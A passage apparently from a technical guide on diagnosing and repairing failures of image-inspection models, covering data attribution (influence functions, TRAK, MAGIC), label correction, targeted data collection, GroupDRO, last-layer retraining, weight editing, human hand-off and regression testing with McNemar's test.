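For the last check, the team wants to know which training pictures led the model to miss a particular crack. The direct method is to leave out each picture in turn, retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears. With 10,000 pictures, this takes 10,000 training runs. Data attribution estimates the results without all this retraining.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a technique from classical statistics to this problem. It calculates how the loss on a test picture would change if a training picture z counted slightly more:

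influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(test) are the gradients of the loss on the training picture and the test picture. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Removing z, one of n training pictures, reduces its share of the average loss from 1/n to zero, so the predicted change in the test loss is −influence/n. If this is negative, the model would do better on the test picture without z.

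A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the estimate. It fits the numbers 1, 2 and 9, with a loss of ½(z − θ)² for each number z. The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the 9 is then 4 − 9 = −5, and H is 1, so giving the 9 more weight would raise θ at a rate of 5. Removing the 9 changes its weight by −1/3, so the estimated shift in θ is −5/3, from 4 to 2.33. The exact value after removal is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

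The estimate is too small because the formula keeps H fixed, although removing one of three numbers reduces H by a third. Dividing the estimated shift of −1.67 by the remaining two-thirds gives the correct shift, −2.5. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple model trained on handwritten digits.

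The training pictures that most influence a prediction may not be the ones most similar to the test picture, so a search for similar pictures can miss them. In a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training picture of a 7 that lowered the model's confidence on a test picture of another 7, because the two differed so much in the features the model used.

### Why the estimates degrade in deep networks

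The formula assumes that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, and training usually stops before the lowest point of any of them. Retraining without one picture can therefore end in a different valley, which a calculation at the old position cannot predict. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in ResNet-50 and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the test picture. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the reason unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

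A further difficulty is that teams tend to suspect a whole batch of pictures, such as everything one person labelled on a Friday, and rarely a single one. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can change the weights so much that a straight-line estimate becomes inaccurate. Removing the 9 had this effect because it was a third of the data. The paper adds a second-order term, which improved the estimates for linear models.

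### TRAK and its successors

Researchers now judge attribution methods by how well they predict the effect of removing training data. They retrain the model many times, each time without a different random part of the training set, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in a test picture's loss. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the changes perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls this measure the linear datamodeling score.

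The most accurate method at that time, datamodels, learned the influence of each picture from tens of thousands of such retrained models. TRAK needs only a handful:

1. It approximates the trained network by a linear model that behaves the same way near the final weights.
2. It computes the gradient of the model's output for every training picture and compresses it by random projection, which reduces millions of numbers to a short list while roughly preserving similarities.
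3. It applies a known formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier for which influence estimates work well.
4. It averages the results over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines TRAK's approximations mathematically. The linear model and the compression can both cause large errors, so the exact ranking of pictures is unreliable, but TRAK still separates highly influential pictures from weakly influential ones. The main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, unlike most vision networks, although the paper's experiments agree with the theory. A plant can reasonably use TRAK to pick 50 pictures for inspection, but which of them ranks first means little.

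*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It works backwards through every step of the training run and adds up how each picture's weight affected the result. It recreates intermediate versions of the model from saved checkpoints, so it does not have to store them all. When random 1% portions of CIFAR-10 were removed, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real changes, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. This test suits MAGIC because the test fixes all the randomness in training and concerns one specific model, while TRAK predicts the average over many runs. MAGIC is less accurate when larger portions are removed, and some training programs need changes before the calculation works.

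MAGIC's main drawback is that each test picture takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one picture, this is less computing than TRAK needs, but 500 pictures take as much as at least 1,500 training runs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to cover 500 test pictures with fewer backward passes by measuring combinations of pictures. Their method, SPELL, reached a correlation of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, while MAGIC reached 0.91 with all 500. SPELL does better than other methods with the same amount of computing, but it still explains individual pictures poorly.

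For an error slice, the team may not need to explain each error separately. A single pass can handle any weighted sum of test losses, so the team can add up the losses on 80 missed cracks and estimate which training pictures raised the total. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC similarly to guide data collection for robots, estimating how each recorded movement affects performance in the target setting.

Attribution can rank only the pictures in the training set. If none of them shows glare, the program will still list the most influential ones, but none will be the cause. The fourth check therefore starts by counting the training pictures that show the condition. Even a plausible list is only a hypothesis until the team has retrained the model without the listed pictures. The team should compare the result with runs that leave out the same number of random pictures, and repeat both several times because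 results vary by chance.

### Errors with a common origin, and poisoned data

Methods such as Domino group errors that look alike, while InfEmbed, the method in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), groups errors that have similar causes in the training data. For each test picture, it estimates the influence of every training picture, compresses these estimates into a short embedding and clusters the embeddings. It then explains each cluster by the training pictures that most influenced it. Two missed cracks under glare might look the same but fall into different clusters, one linked to cracked housings mislabeled "sound" and the other to scratched housings that resemble cracked ones. The repair is to correct the labels for the first cluster and add more examples for the second. However, poor influence estimates produce poor clusters, and the estimates are least reliable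 for large networks.

Attribution can also help uncover poisoned data, meaning training pictures that someone has altered or added to make the model fail. Koh and Liang showed that such pictures can look normal to a person and still reverse a network's answer on a chosen test picture. A team that notices a suspicious mistake can list the training pictures that most influenced it and check whether they share a supplier, an upload date or a small mark in one corner. Park and colleagues name this as one use of attribution. But the search starts from a failure, so it cannot reveal an attack that depends on a mark nobody has tested. Attackers can also use the same mathematics. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the computation behind MAGIC and also uses it to design poisoned data that lowered a model's overall accuracy.

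## Choosing and carrying out a repair

Once a team knows why a model fails on a slice, it can rule out most repairs. If someone damaged the model during conversion, the team undoes the damage and needs no new pictures. The other causes call for different kinds of work:

| Repair | Suitable cause | Cost | Data needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | wrong, missing or inconsistent labels | reviewers' time, retraining | existing pictures | a hasty review adds errors |
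| Collect or retrieve pictures | condition rare or absent in the training data | search, labelling, retraining | a large unlabelled pool, or staged pictures | other slices get worse |
| Generate pictures | rare condition that is hard to photograph | building and checking a generator, retraining | some real examples, often without labels | the model learns the generator's flaws |
| Reweight training pictures | weak slice that the training data already contain | retraining, some tuning | slice membership of each training picture | mislabelled or hopeless examples dominate training |
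| Retrain the last layer | shortcut | minutes of computing | a small labelled set in which the shortcut fails | no effect if the earlier layers miss the relevant detail |
| Edit weights | a few known errors, or a written requirement | specialist work, computing | failing examples, and examples to preserve | new errors outside the requirement |
| Restrict use | too little information in the picture, or no repair ready in time | staff time or lost output | a reliable way to recognise the condition | unrecognised cases still reach the model |

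Computing is often the smaller part of the work in a repair. Penquitt and colleagues fine-tuned each of their detectors in one to two hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, but their soft labels required votes from at least 11 people per object.

### What corrected labels do for a retrained model

Large numbers of wrong labels clearly harm training. Schubert and colleagues trained the same detector on driving pictures with and without planted label errors. Its mAP was 0.8 points higher with 6,227 pictures and unmodified labels than with twice as many pictures and an error rate of 20%.

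Natural errors are often milder, and correcting them may improve a model only slightly. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) describes an automatic correction of the boxes in 100 drone videos. Human operators preferred the new boxes in 66 of the videos. Training a detector on the corrected boxes raised its hit rate on the original test labels from 97.5 to 98.0 and its pointing accuracy from 73.6 to 74.8. The old and new boxes in the 66 videos overlapped by 86% on average, so the correction mostly shifted boxes that were roughly right.

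Kim, Munsif and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets*, corrected COCO without human labellers. Their program uses loss and gradients to flag suspicious labels. It then predicts new boxes on transformed copies of each picture, maps them back to the original, merges duplicates, checks each box's class with a second model and adjusts its position. This added more than 200,000 labels for small objects. They trained five detectors on both versions of the dataset and tested them on four validation sets. The detectors trained on the corrected labels did consistently better, especially on validation sets with high-quality labels.

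By contrast, Kim and colleagues note that an earlier correction of COCO by trained people tended to lower mAP. mAP can fall even when the new labels are no worse than the old ones. Suppose a plant adds labels for faint scratches to its training pictures but not to its test pictures. The retrained model finds the faint scratches, and the evaluation program counts each one as a false alarm. To measure the effect of a correction, the plant has to score the old and new models on the same test labels, which must follow the rules it wants the model to learn.

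Even a thorough correction leaves errors. Experts who checked the new labels of Penquitt and colleagues found that about 6% of visible objects in COCO and 12% in KITTI still had no label. Training on soft labels brought the detectors' confidence slightly closer to the human votes. The team attributes the small gain to loss functions designed for a single correct answer.

Correcting labels should help most where errors are frequent or concentrated in a small subset of the data, which has too few examples for the errors to average out. If reviewers find nothing worse than slightly loose bounding boxes, the team will probably gain more from new images.

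### Finding more pictures of a weak category

A company with a camera fleet may already have the pictures it needs, unlabelled, among millions of others. Liang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, automated the search for them. Their system improves a driving detector in four steps:

1. **Find the weakness.** A VLM describes each picture, and the program compares the description with the detector's list of classes. An object that appears in the description but not on the list is a candidate for a new category.
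2. **Retrieve pictures.** The program searches the unlabelled pool for pictures that match the category.
3. **Label and retrain.** An open-vocabulary detector, which can look for any object named in words, draws boxes around the new objects. The driving detector then trains on these boxes.
4. **Verify.** A language model describes varied scenes that contain the category, and the program looks for matching pictures. People check the detector's predictions on them, and their corrections feed another round of training.

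On new categories, the open-vocabulary detector OWL-v2 had an average precision of 9.7% by itself. The driving detector reached 12.0% after training on automatic labels and 14.2% after the verification round. With human labels for all the training pictures, it reached 24.1%. The automatic system closed about a third of the gap between OWL-v2 and full human labelling. Applying the method to OWL-v2 raised its score to 13.2% without human labels, but Liang and colleagues preferred a conventional detector because it runs faster in a car.

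Training a detector on a new category can also make it lose its ability to detect the old ones, so the team has to include the old categories in the training and test the detector on them afterwards. Liang and colleagues advise human oversight of the process.

A more recent system leaves the labelling to people and automates the choice of pictures. Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025), in *Mcity Data Engine*, wanted to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists by fisheye cameras at road junctions in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The best of the twelve open-vocabulary detectors they tried had an F1 of only 0.30 on these distorted pictures. They therefore ran five detectors and accepted an object only if at least three agreed. Keeping only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists removed 99.3% of the stream. People then labelled 100 frames, which roughly doubled the number of labelled pedestrians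 and cyclists.

The measured gain depended on which version of the model the team kept. Training produces a new version after every pass through the data, and the version with the best recall rarely has the best mAP. The table gives relative changes compared with training on the old pictures alone.

| Version kept | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mAP50 | +17.5% | +4.2% | −2.5% |
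| Best recall | −9.9% | −39.2% | +26.1% |
| Best combination of mAP50 and F1 | +14.5% | −6.1% | +12.8% |

An engineer who looked only at the first row would have deployed a model that misses slightly more pedestrians than before. Bogdoll and colleagues recommend the third. Adding people in dense crowds to the training labels reduced the best gain in mAP50 from 17.5% to 6.9%, so more labels did not always help. The reported gains may be too high because the team chose the versions on the same validation images that it used to measure them. The team also did not test 100 randomly chosen frames for comparison.

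### Targeted and random additions of equal size

More data of any kind usually improves a model, so to show that targeting helped, a targeted collection has to improve the model more than a random one of the same size. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for HiBug2. They ranked the error slices found on validation images, added images from a separate pool that matched the worst slices, retrained the models and scored them on a third set.

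| Task and score | Pictures added | Before | Random | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear species, accuracy | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Body pose, average precision | 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Cars and pedestrians, mAP | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

Targeted pictures did better than random ones in all three tasks. Random pictures achieved nearly two-thirds of HiBug2's gain in classification but only an eighth in detection. The results are averages over five runs. Chen and colleagues do not give the spread between runs, so the smaller differences, such as the one between random selection and HiBug on body pose, may be due to chance.

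Targeting helps more when the condition is rare in the pool. If 2% of the pictures show night scenes, 500 random pictures contain about ten of them, while a search can return 500. In a pool where every condition is equally common, a random sample already covers the ones the model handles poorly. This probably explains why random pictures did better than targeted ones in Sarkar's SDRS experiment. Searching also takes time, because the program must tag the pool first. HiBug2 takes about 30 minutes to process 10,000 pictures with 50 queries running in parallel.

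A narrow collection can harm the rest of the model. In another test, Chen and colleagues repaired a single slice, white teddy bears in a sitting pose, by fine-tuning the classifier on 20 matching pictures. They then measured its accuracy on three groups of validation pictures:

| Validation pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Error slices that share a tag with it | 0.840 | 0.862 |
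| Error slices that share no tag with it | 0.829 | 0.791 |

Related slices improved a little, which suggests that they shared a cause with the repaired slice. Unrelated slices lost almost four percentage points. If the repaired, related and unrelated slices made up 2%, 18% and 80% of a plant's pictures, overall accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points even though the repair had succeeded. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the 20 pictures. Teams commonly reduce this risk by mixing the new pictures with a sample of the old training data.

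### Generated pictures

Generated pictures can represent conditions that are hard to photograph. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) used CycleGAN to turn daytime street pictures into night scenes. CycleGAN trains two generators together, one for day to night and one for night to day, and requires each to undo the other's changes. It therefore doesn't need pictures of the same street by day and by night. The cars stay in place, so each new picture can keep the original's bounding boxes.

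Xu trained a detector on 40,000 real pictures, varying the share of night scenes, both with and without generated pictures, and tested it on real night pictures.

| Real night pictures among the 40,000 | mAP50 without generated pictures | mAP50 with generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

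When the training set had no real night scenes, generated ones raised mAP50 by 6.1 points. Replacing 5,000 day pictures with real night pictures raised it by 10.1 points. The generator, CycleGAN, had itself learned the look of night from 4,386 real night photographs, though it did not need labels for them. A team with that many night pictures would probably do better to label them. If it can label only some of them, generated pictures still help, but the benefit almost disappears once half the training pictures show real night scenes.

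Some generated pictures had flaws, such as green noise in the sky, and Xu expects these to limit the detector's accuracy. In industrial inspection, wrong labels are a greater danger. If the generator smooths out a hairline crack, the picture shows an undamaged housing but is still labelled "cracked". Someone should therefore check a sample of generated pictures against their labels before training starts.

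### Giving the weak slice more weight

If the training set already contains the weak slice, the team can make it count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a slice with 5% of the pictures has 5% of the influence. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g. Suppose 95% of the pictures show day scenes and 5% show night scenes, and training could end in one of two models:

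| Model | Day loss | Night loss | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, and GroupDRO prefers model B. In practice the program gives each group a weight q and updates it after every training step:

new q = old q × exp(η × L_g), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

The step size η determines how fast the weights change. With η = 1 and model A's losses, a single step from equal weights of 0.5 raises the night weight to 0.69 and lowers the day weight to 0.31.

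GroupDRO raises the weight of a group with a high loss, whatever the cause. If half the labels in the night group are wrong, the loss stays high, the group's weight keeps growing and the model trains more and more on wrong labels. The team should therefore correct a group's labels before giving it more weight. A large network can also memorise a small group. Its training loss then drops to nearly zero and GroupDRO stops raising its weight, even if the model still fails on new images from that group.

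### The bicycle experiment

*GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, used GroupDRO to repair a detector that often failed on bicycles partly hidden by a person. It used a VLM to search the COCO training pictures for such bicycles, then fine-tuned the detector on 3,252 pictures with bicycles, once in the ordinary way and once with GroupDRO. Each object's group depended on its class and on whether its picture contained a partly hidden bicycle.

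| Bicycle detection | mAP | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| GroupDRO with GH-ESD slices | 33.6 | 47.1 |

Each repair result is an average of three runs with almost identical scores, so random variation in training does not explain the 5-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the slices explain it, because the two repairs differed in several ways at once.

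The GroupDRO runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times that of ordinary fine-tuning. A detector that starts at 27.2 and trains for only ten passes through the data may improve more because its weights change faster. GroupDRO also averages the loss within each group before combining the groups, so rare kinds of objects gain influence from the start. Grouping by class alone, without slices, would have a similar effect.

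The adaptive part of GroupDRO can have contributed very little. The team set η to 0.00001, and training made about 2,000 updates (ten passes through 3,252 pictures in batches of 16). Even if one group's loss had stayed a full point above another's throughout, its weight would have ended only 2% higher than the other's. Isolating the value of the slices would require a run with the same learning rate and grouping by class, but without the information on hidden bicycles. The scores also cover all bicycles, so they do not measure how much results improved on the partly hidden ones.

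### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right cue. Its earlier layers turn the image into features, and the last layer combines them into an answer. If the features include both the crack and the tray beneath the housing, the last layer may simply put too much weight on the tray.

Suppose c is 1 if the earlier layers detect a crack and t is 1 if they detect a dark tray. Most of the cracked housings in the training set lay on dark trays, and the model learned the score c + 2t − 1.5, where a positive score means "cracked". The team retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations of c and t, and the score becomes 3c − 1.5.

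| Housing | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked, dark tray | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cracked, light tray | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 |
| Sound, dark tray | 0.5 (wrong) | −1.5 |
| Sound, light tray | −1.5 | −1.5 |

This repair takes little compute because it changes only the last layer, which in a ResNet-50 with two classes holds about 4,100 of some 23.5 million weights. The program can compute the features of each picture once and store them, after which training takes minutes. But if the earlier layers can't detect the crack because of glare, c is 0 for both cracked and sound housings, and no last layer can separate them. The team then has to retrain the whole network with pictures of cracks under glare.

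The repair also requires knowing which pictures break the shortcut, and slice discovery can identify them. *GH-ESD* scored each picture by how well it matched any discovered slice, then retrained the last layer on the highest- and lowest-scoring pictures. It measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as land birds on water. On Waterbirds, this accuracy was 89% to 90% with slices from GH-ESD, Domino or FACTS, and the differences were within the variation between runs. For blond hair in the CelebA portraits, where the model had linked hair colour to gender, it was 88% with slices from GH-ESD, 83% with Domino and 60% with FACTS. Poor slices can therefore spoil this repair, although the comparison does not include the accuracy before it.

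### Editing weights to meet a stated requirement

All the repairs described so far rely on training, which makes the desired behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A program can instead express that behaviour as conditions on the model's weights and calculate the smallest change that satisfies them.

Suppose the last layer computes the score x₁ − x₂ from two features, and a positive score again means "cracked". Housing A is cracked but scores −1, so the team requires a score of at least 0.5 for it. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes to the weights, turns the formula into 1.3x₁ − 0.4x₂. This repairs housing A but makes the model reject housing B, which is sound. The team therefore adds the condition that B's score must not exceed its original value, and the program returns −3.5x₁ + 2x₂.

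| Housing | x₁ | x₂ | Original score | After first edit | After second edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cracked | 1 | 2 | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, sound | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.7 (wrong) | −0.5 |
| C, cracked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | −5 (wrong) |

Both edits meet the team's requirement, but the second also makes the model miss housing C, which the requirement didn't include. A and B have similar features but need different answers, so the program could only separate them by changing the weights a lot. A change that large is a useful warning that the model may now get other pictures wrong. A real last layer has thousands of weights, which leaves more room for small edits, but the guarantee still covers only the pictures in the requirement.

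The guarantee can extend to a whole range of pictures. In a network that uses only ReLUs and other piecewise linear steps, the features follow straight lines as a picture's brightness changes, with bends where a ReLU switches on or off. If the score is high enough at both ends of a straight piece, it is high enough everywhere in between. For the neuron that computes 2x − 0.9, the bend is at a brightness of 0.45, so a requirement for every brightness from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes three conditions, at 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6. As in verification, a deep network can have too many bends to list. Editing an earlier layer is even harder because it moves the bends in the layers after it.

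If the conditions contradict each other, the program can prove that no edit to this layer satisfies them all. The team then knows that the features lack the necessary information and can stop adjusting the last layer. Weight editing suits a short, firm requirement, such as that the station must never pass a handful of reference parts. Fixing a broad weakness such as glare would take so many examples that ordinary retraining is usually simpler.

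### Restricting use and handing cases to a person

Changing the model can't repair some weaknesses. A simple test is to show the failing pictures to experienced inspectors without telling them the answer. If they can't find the defect either, the pictures probably don't contain enough information, and the plant needs a better lamp or camera. Until it has one, it should exclude the condition that causes the failures from the system's operational design domain. It should do the same if a repair is possible but will take months, and each failure in the meantime could injure someone.

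In a factory, restricting use often means sending certain parts to a person. Take the plant with 100 cracked housings a day, five of them under glare, and a customer who accepts two missed cracks a day. Suppose the model misses 40% of the cracks under glare and 1% of the others. It then misses 2 + 0.95 = 2.95 a day, which is too many. The plant adds a filter that recognises 90% of the pictures with glare and sends those parts to an inspector, who misses 10% of the cracks:

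- The inspector receives 4.5 of the five cracked housings under glare and misses 0.45.
- The model receives the other 0.5 and misses 0.2.
- The model still misses 0.95 of the remaining 95.

The total is 1.6 missed cracks a day, which is within the limit. Glare affects 500 of the 10,000 housings a day, and the filter sends 450 of them to the inspector. Checking them takes two and a half hours at 20 seconds each.

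This works only if the filter responds to something other than the model's confidence, because a model that has learned to ignore cracks under glare may be very confident that the housing is sound. A direct measurement, such as the share of overexposed pixels, is safer. The plant also has to measure the inspector's miss rate, which may rise when the inspector checks hundreds of mostly sound parts.

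An automated driving system can't pass unclear images to a human inspector, and a driver who has stopped paying attention can't take over within a second. The system therefore has to detect fading visibility early, warn the driver and slow down, or not start in conditions it can't handle. A camera system that monitors people near a press should similarly stop the press when the image is too poor to interpret reliably. Each stop interrupts production, and if stops are frequent, workers may be tempted to switch the system off.

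A restriction can be temporary. The plant can save pictures of the parts the inspector judged, labelled with the inspector's verdicts, which the next retraining needs. It must set aside enough of these pictures to test the 5% limit for glare.

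## Checking that a repair worked and broke nothing else

A new model will almost always get some of the old one's failures right, even if the repair did nothing, so testing it only on those images doesn't show that the repair worked. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If these differences split evenly between corrections and new errors, the second model corrected about a quarter of the first one's errors by chance and made just as many new ones. A team that tests only on the old failures would miss the new errors.

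If the failing images were added to the training data, the new model may have memorised them without learning to handle glare in general. An edit made to satisfy written conditions always succeeds on the images those conditions cover. In both cases, success on the failing images doesn't show that the repair works on new ones. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore measures the benefit on a separate set of similar images and the damage on another set, called the drawdown set.

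### Three sets of images

A team needs to divide its images before diagnosis begins:

| Set | Purpose | What developers may see |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis set | finding error slices, comparing possible repairs | images, labels and errors |
| Repair set | training, including corrected labels and added images | everything |
| Locked test set | judging the finished repair | only whether the model passed |

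Images collected later need the same division. The team should assign them at random, in whole production batches, before anyone looks at the model's results on them.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) presents a system that enforces such a division. It encrypts the test set so that only the people who label the images can open it. After each new version of the model, it shows developers the gap between the model's scores on the validation set, which they can inspect, and on the hidden test set. If the gap grows, the developers have fitted the model to the validation images they keep inspecting and need new ones.

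### How a test set wears out

Every result from the locked test set gives developers some information about it that they may use when they build the next model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment on random numbers with random labels, where no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training set and the test set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on that test set but only about 50% on new data.

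Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the test set. If the training and test scores are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. This prevented the false result, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a plant with a 1% limit.

Reusing a test set during ordinary development seems to do much less harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and chose training settings using either the test set or a separate validation set. On CIFAR-10, both methods picked the same model in nearly half of the runs. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy, but usually by less than the variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. After years of heavy use of the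 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, researchers also built new ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation: successive models make similar predictions, so each result adds little new information.

This evidence mostly concerns a single overall score, while a team that repairs slices wants a score for each one. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that feedback on many criteria can make a reused test set unreliable much faster than feedback on a single score. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of existing models and using the feedback to build a final model. That model ranked first on the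 reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials when the feedback covered separate tasks, and in 49% when it covered only the overall score. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" for the whole set of slices is a simple precaution.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled images such a policy needs. To check that accuracy exceeds a limit, with an error tolerance ε and a permitted chance δ of a wrong estimate, the number is

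n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, one model needs about 1,840 images. For 32 models, the answer depends on what the developers learn:

- If they see no results until the end, the program divides δ by 32, and 2,536 images are enough.
- If they see a pass or fail after every model, there are 2³² possible sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different next model. Dividing δ by 2³² gives 6,279 images.
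- If the team replaces the test set as soon as a model passes, the developers have seen only failures until then. There are just 32 such histories, so 2,536 images suffice again.

Reducing the tolerance from five percentage points to one takes 25 times as many images, or about 157,000 for the second policy. Renggli and colleagues reduce the labelling by comparing the new model directly with the old one, since only images on which their predictions differ can affect the difference in accuracy. If the predictions differ on at most 10% of images, each new model needs about 2,200 labels. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each used one into a validation set, which gives the plant more images for diagnosis.

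### Counting what the repair broke

A regression is an image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the plant tests both models on 10,000 images of different housings, and errors fall from 400 to 370:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,510 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 120 | 280 |

The repair fixed 120 images and broke 90. Fixing 30 images and breaking none would have given the same total of 370, so the two error rates alone do not show how many results changed.

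McNemar's test checks whether the net gain could be chance. It ignores the 9,790 images on which both models were right or both were wrong. If neither model were better, each of the other 210 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The test divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

(120 − 90)² / (120 + 90) = 4.3

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04), so the new model probably does make fewer errors overall. Comparing the two error rates as if they came from separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.27, and the team might dismiss a real gain as noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, warn that the same mistake hides real losses when companies compress language models. With a one-sided version of McNemar's test, they could confirm a loss as small as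 0.3 percentage points. They also point out that rounding differences between hardware can change a model's answers. The plant should therefore run both models on the factory computer.

The p-value doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Suppose the 120 fixed images consist of 110 false rejects and 10 missed cracks, while the 90 broken ones consist of 60 false rejects and 30 missed cracks. The plant now rejects 50 fewer good housings but misses 20 more cracks. For missed cracks alone, McNemar's test gives (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10, or a p-value of about 0.002, so the evidence that the new model is worse at finding cracks, its main job, is stronger than the evidence that it makes fewer errors overall. New failures can also do extra harm because people have adapted to the old ones. An inspector who knows that the station misses cracks near the flange will check that area, but won't check a corner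 where the station has always been reliable.

The usual formula is too rough for small slices, so the team should calculate the exact probability. If a repair fixes eight glare images and breaks two, the exact p-value is 0.11. With fewer than six changed images, the result cannot reach the usual 5% significance level. A high p-value in a small slice therefore does not show that the repair did no harm there.

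Studies also use different denominators for regression rates. Yan and colleagues divide regressions by all test images, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the images the old model got right. In the example, the two rates are almost equal, at 0.90% and 0.94%. But if the old model found 120 of 200 cracks under glare and the new one misses 12 of those, the rate is 6% by the first method and 10% by the second.

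### Training a new model to keep the old one's successes

Regressions are common even when nobody changes anything important. *ELODI* (2022) reports regressions on 4% to 5% of images between leading classifiers with identical error rates. Yan and colleagues found that starting from the old model's weights reduces regressions but does not eliminate them. *NeuRecover* (2022) describes a "shuffling effect" in which retraining causes many improvements and regressions within the same class.

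Yan and colleagues introduced positive-congruent training to reduce both the error rate and the number of regressions. Their main method, focal distillation, penalizes any difference between the new model's output and the old one's. The penalty is six times as heavy on training images that the old model got right, so the new model can more easily depart from the old one's mistakes.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses updates that add new classes. Its method gives the new classes a bonus only during training, which forces the model to separate the old classes more clearly. The model also learns from the outputs of both the old model and a new model trained in the ordinary way.

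The table shows results on ImageNet. The share of fixed images equals the old error rate minus the new error rate, plus the share of broken images.

| Update | Training method | Broken | Fixed | Error rate after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | ordinary | 6.4% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Same network trained again | focal distillation | 2.4% | 2.1% | 30.5% |
| Twice as many training images | ordinary | 4.0% | 8.9% | 23.7% |
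| Twice as many training images | focal distillation | 2.9% | 6.5% | 24.8% |
| New classes added (results on old classes) | ordinary | 9.2% | 6.3% | 28.4% |
| New classes added (results on old classes) | margin preserving | 6.1% | 7.0% | 24.7% |

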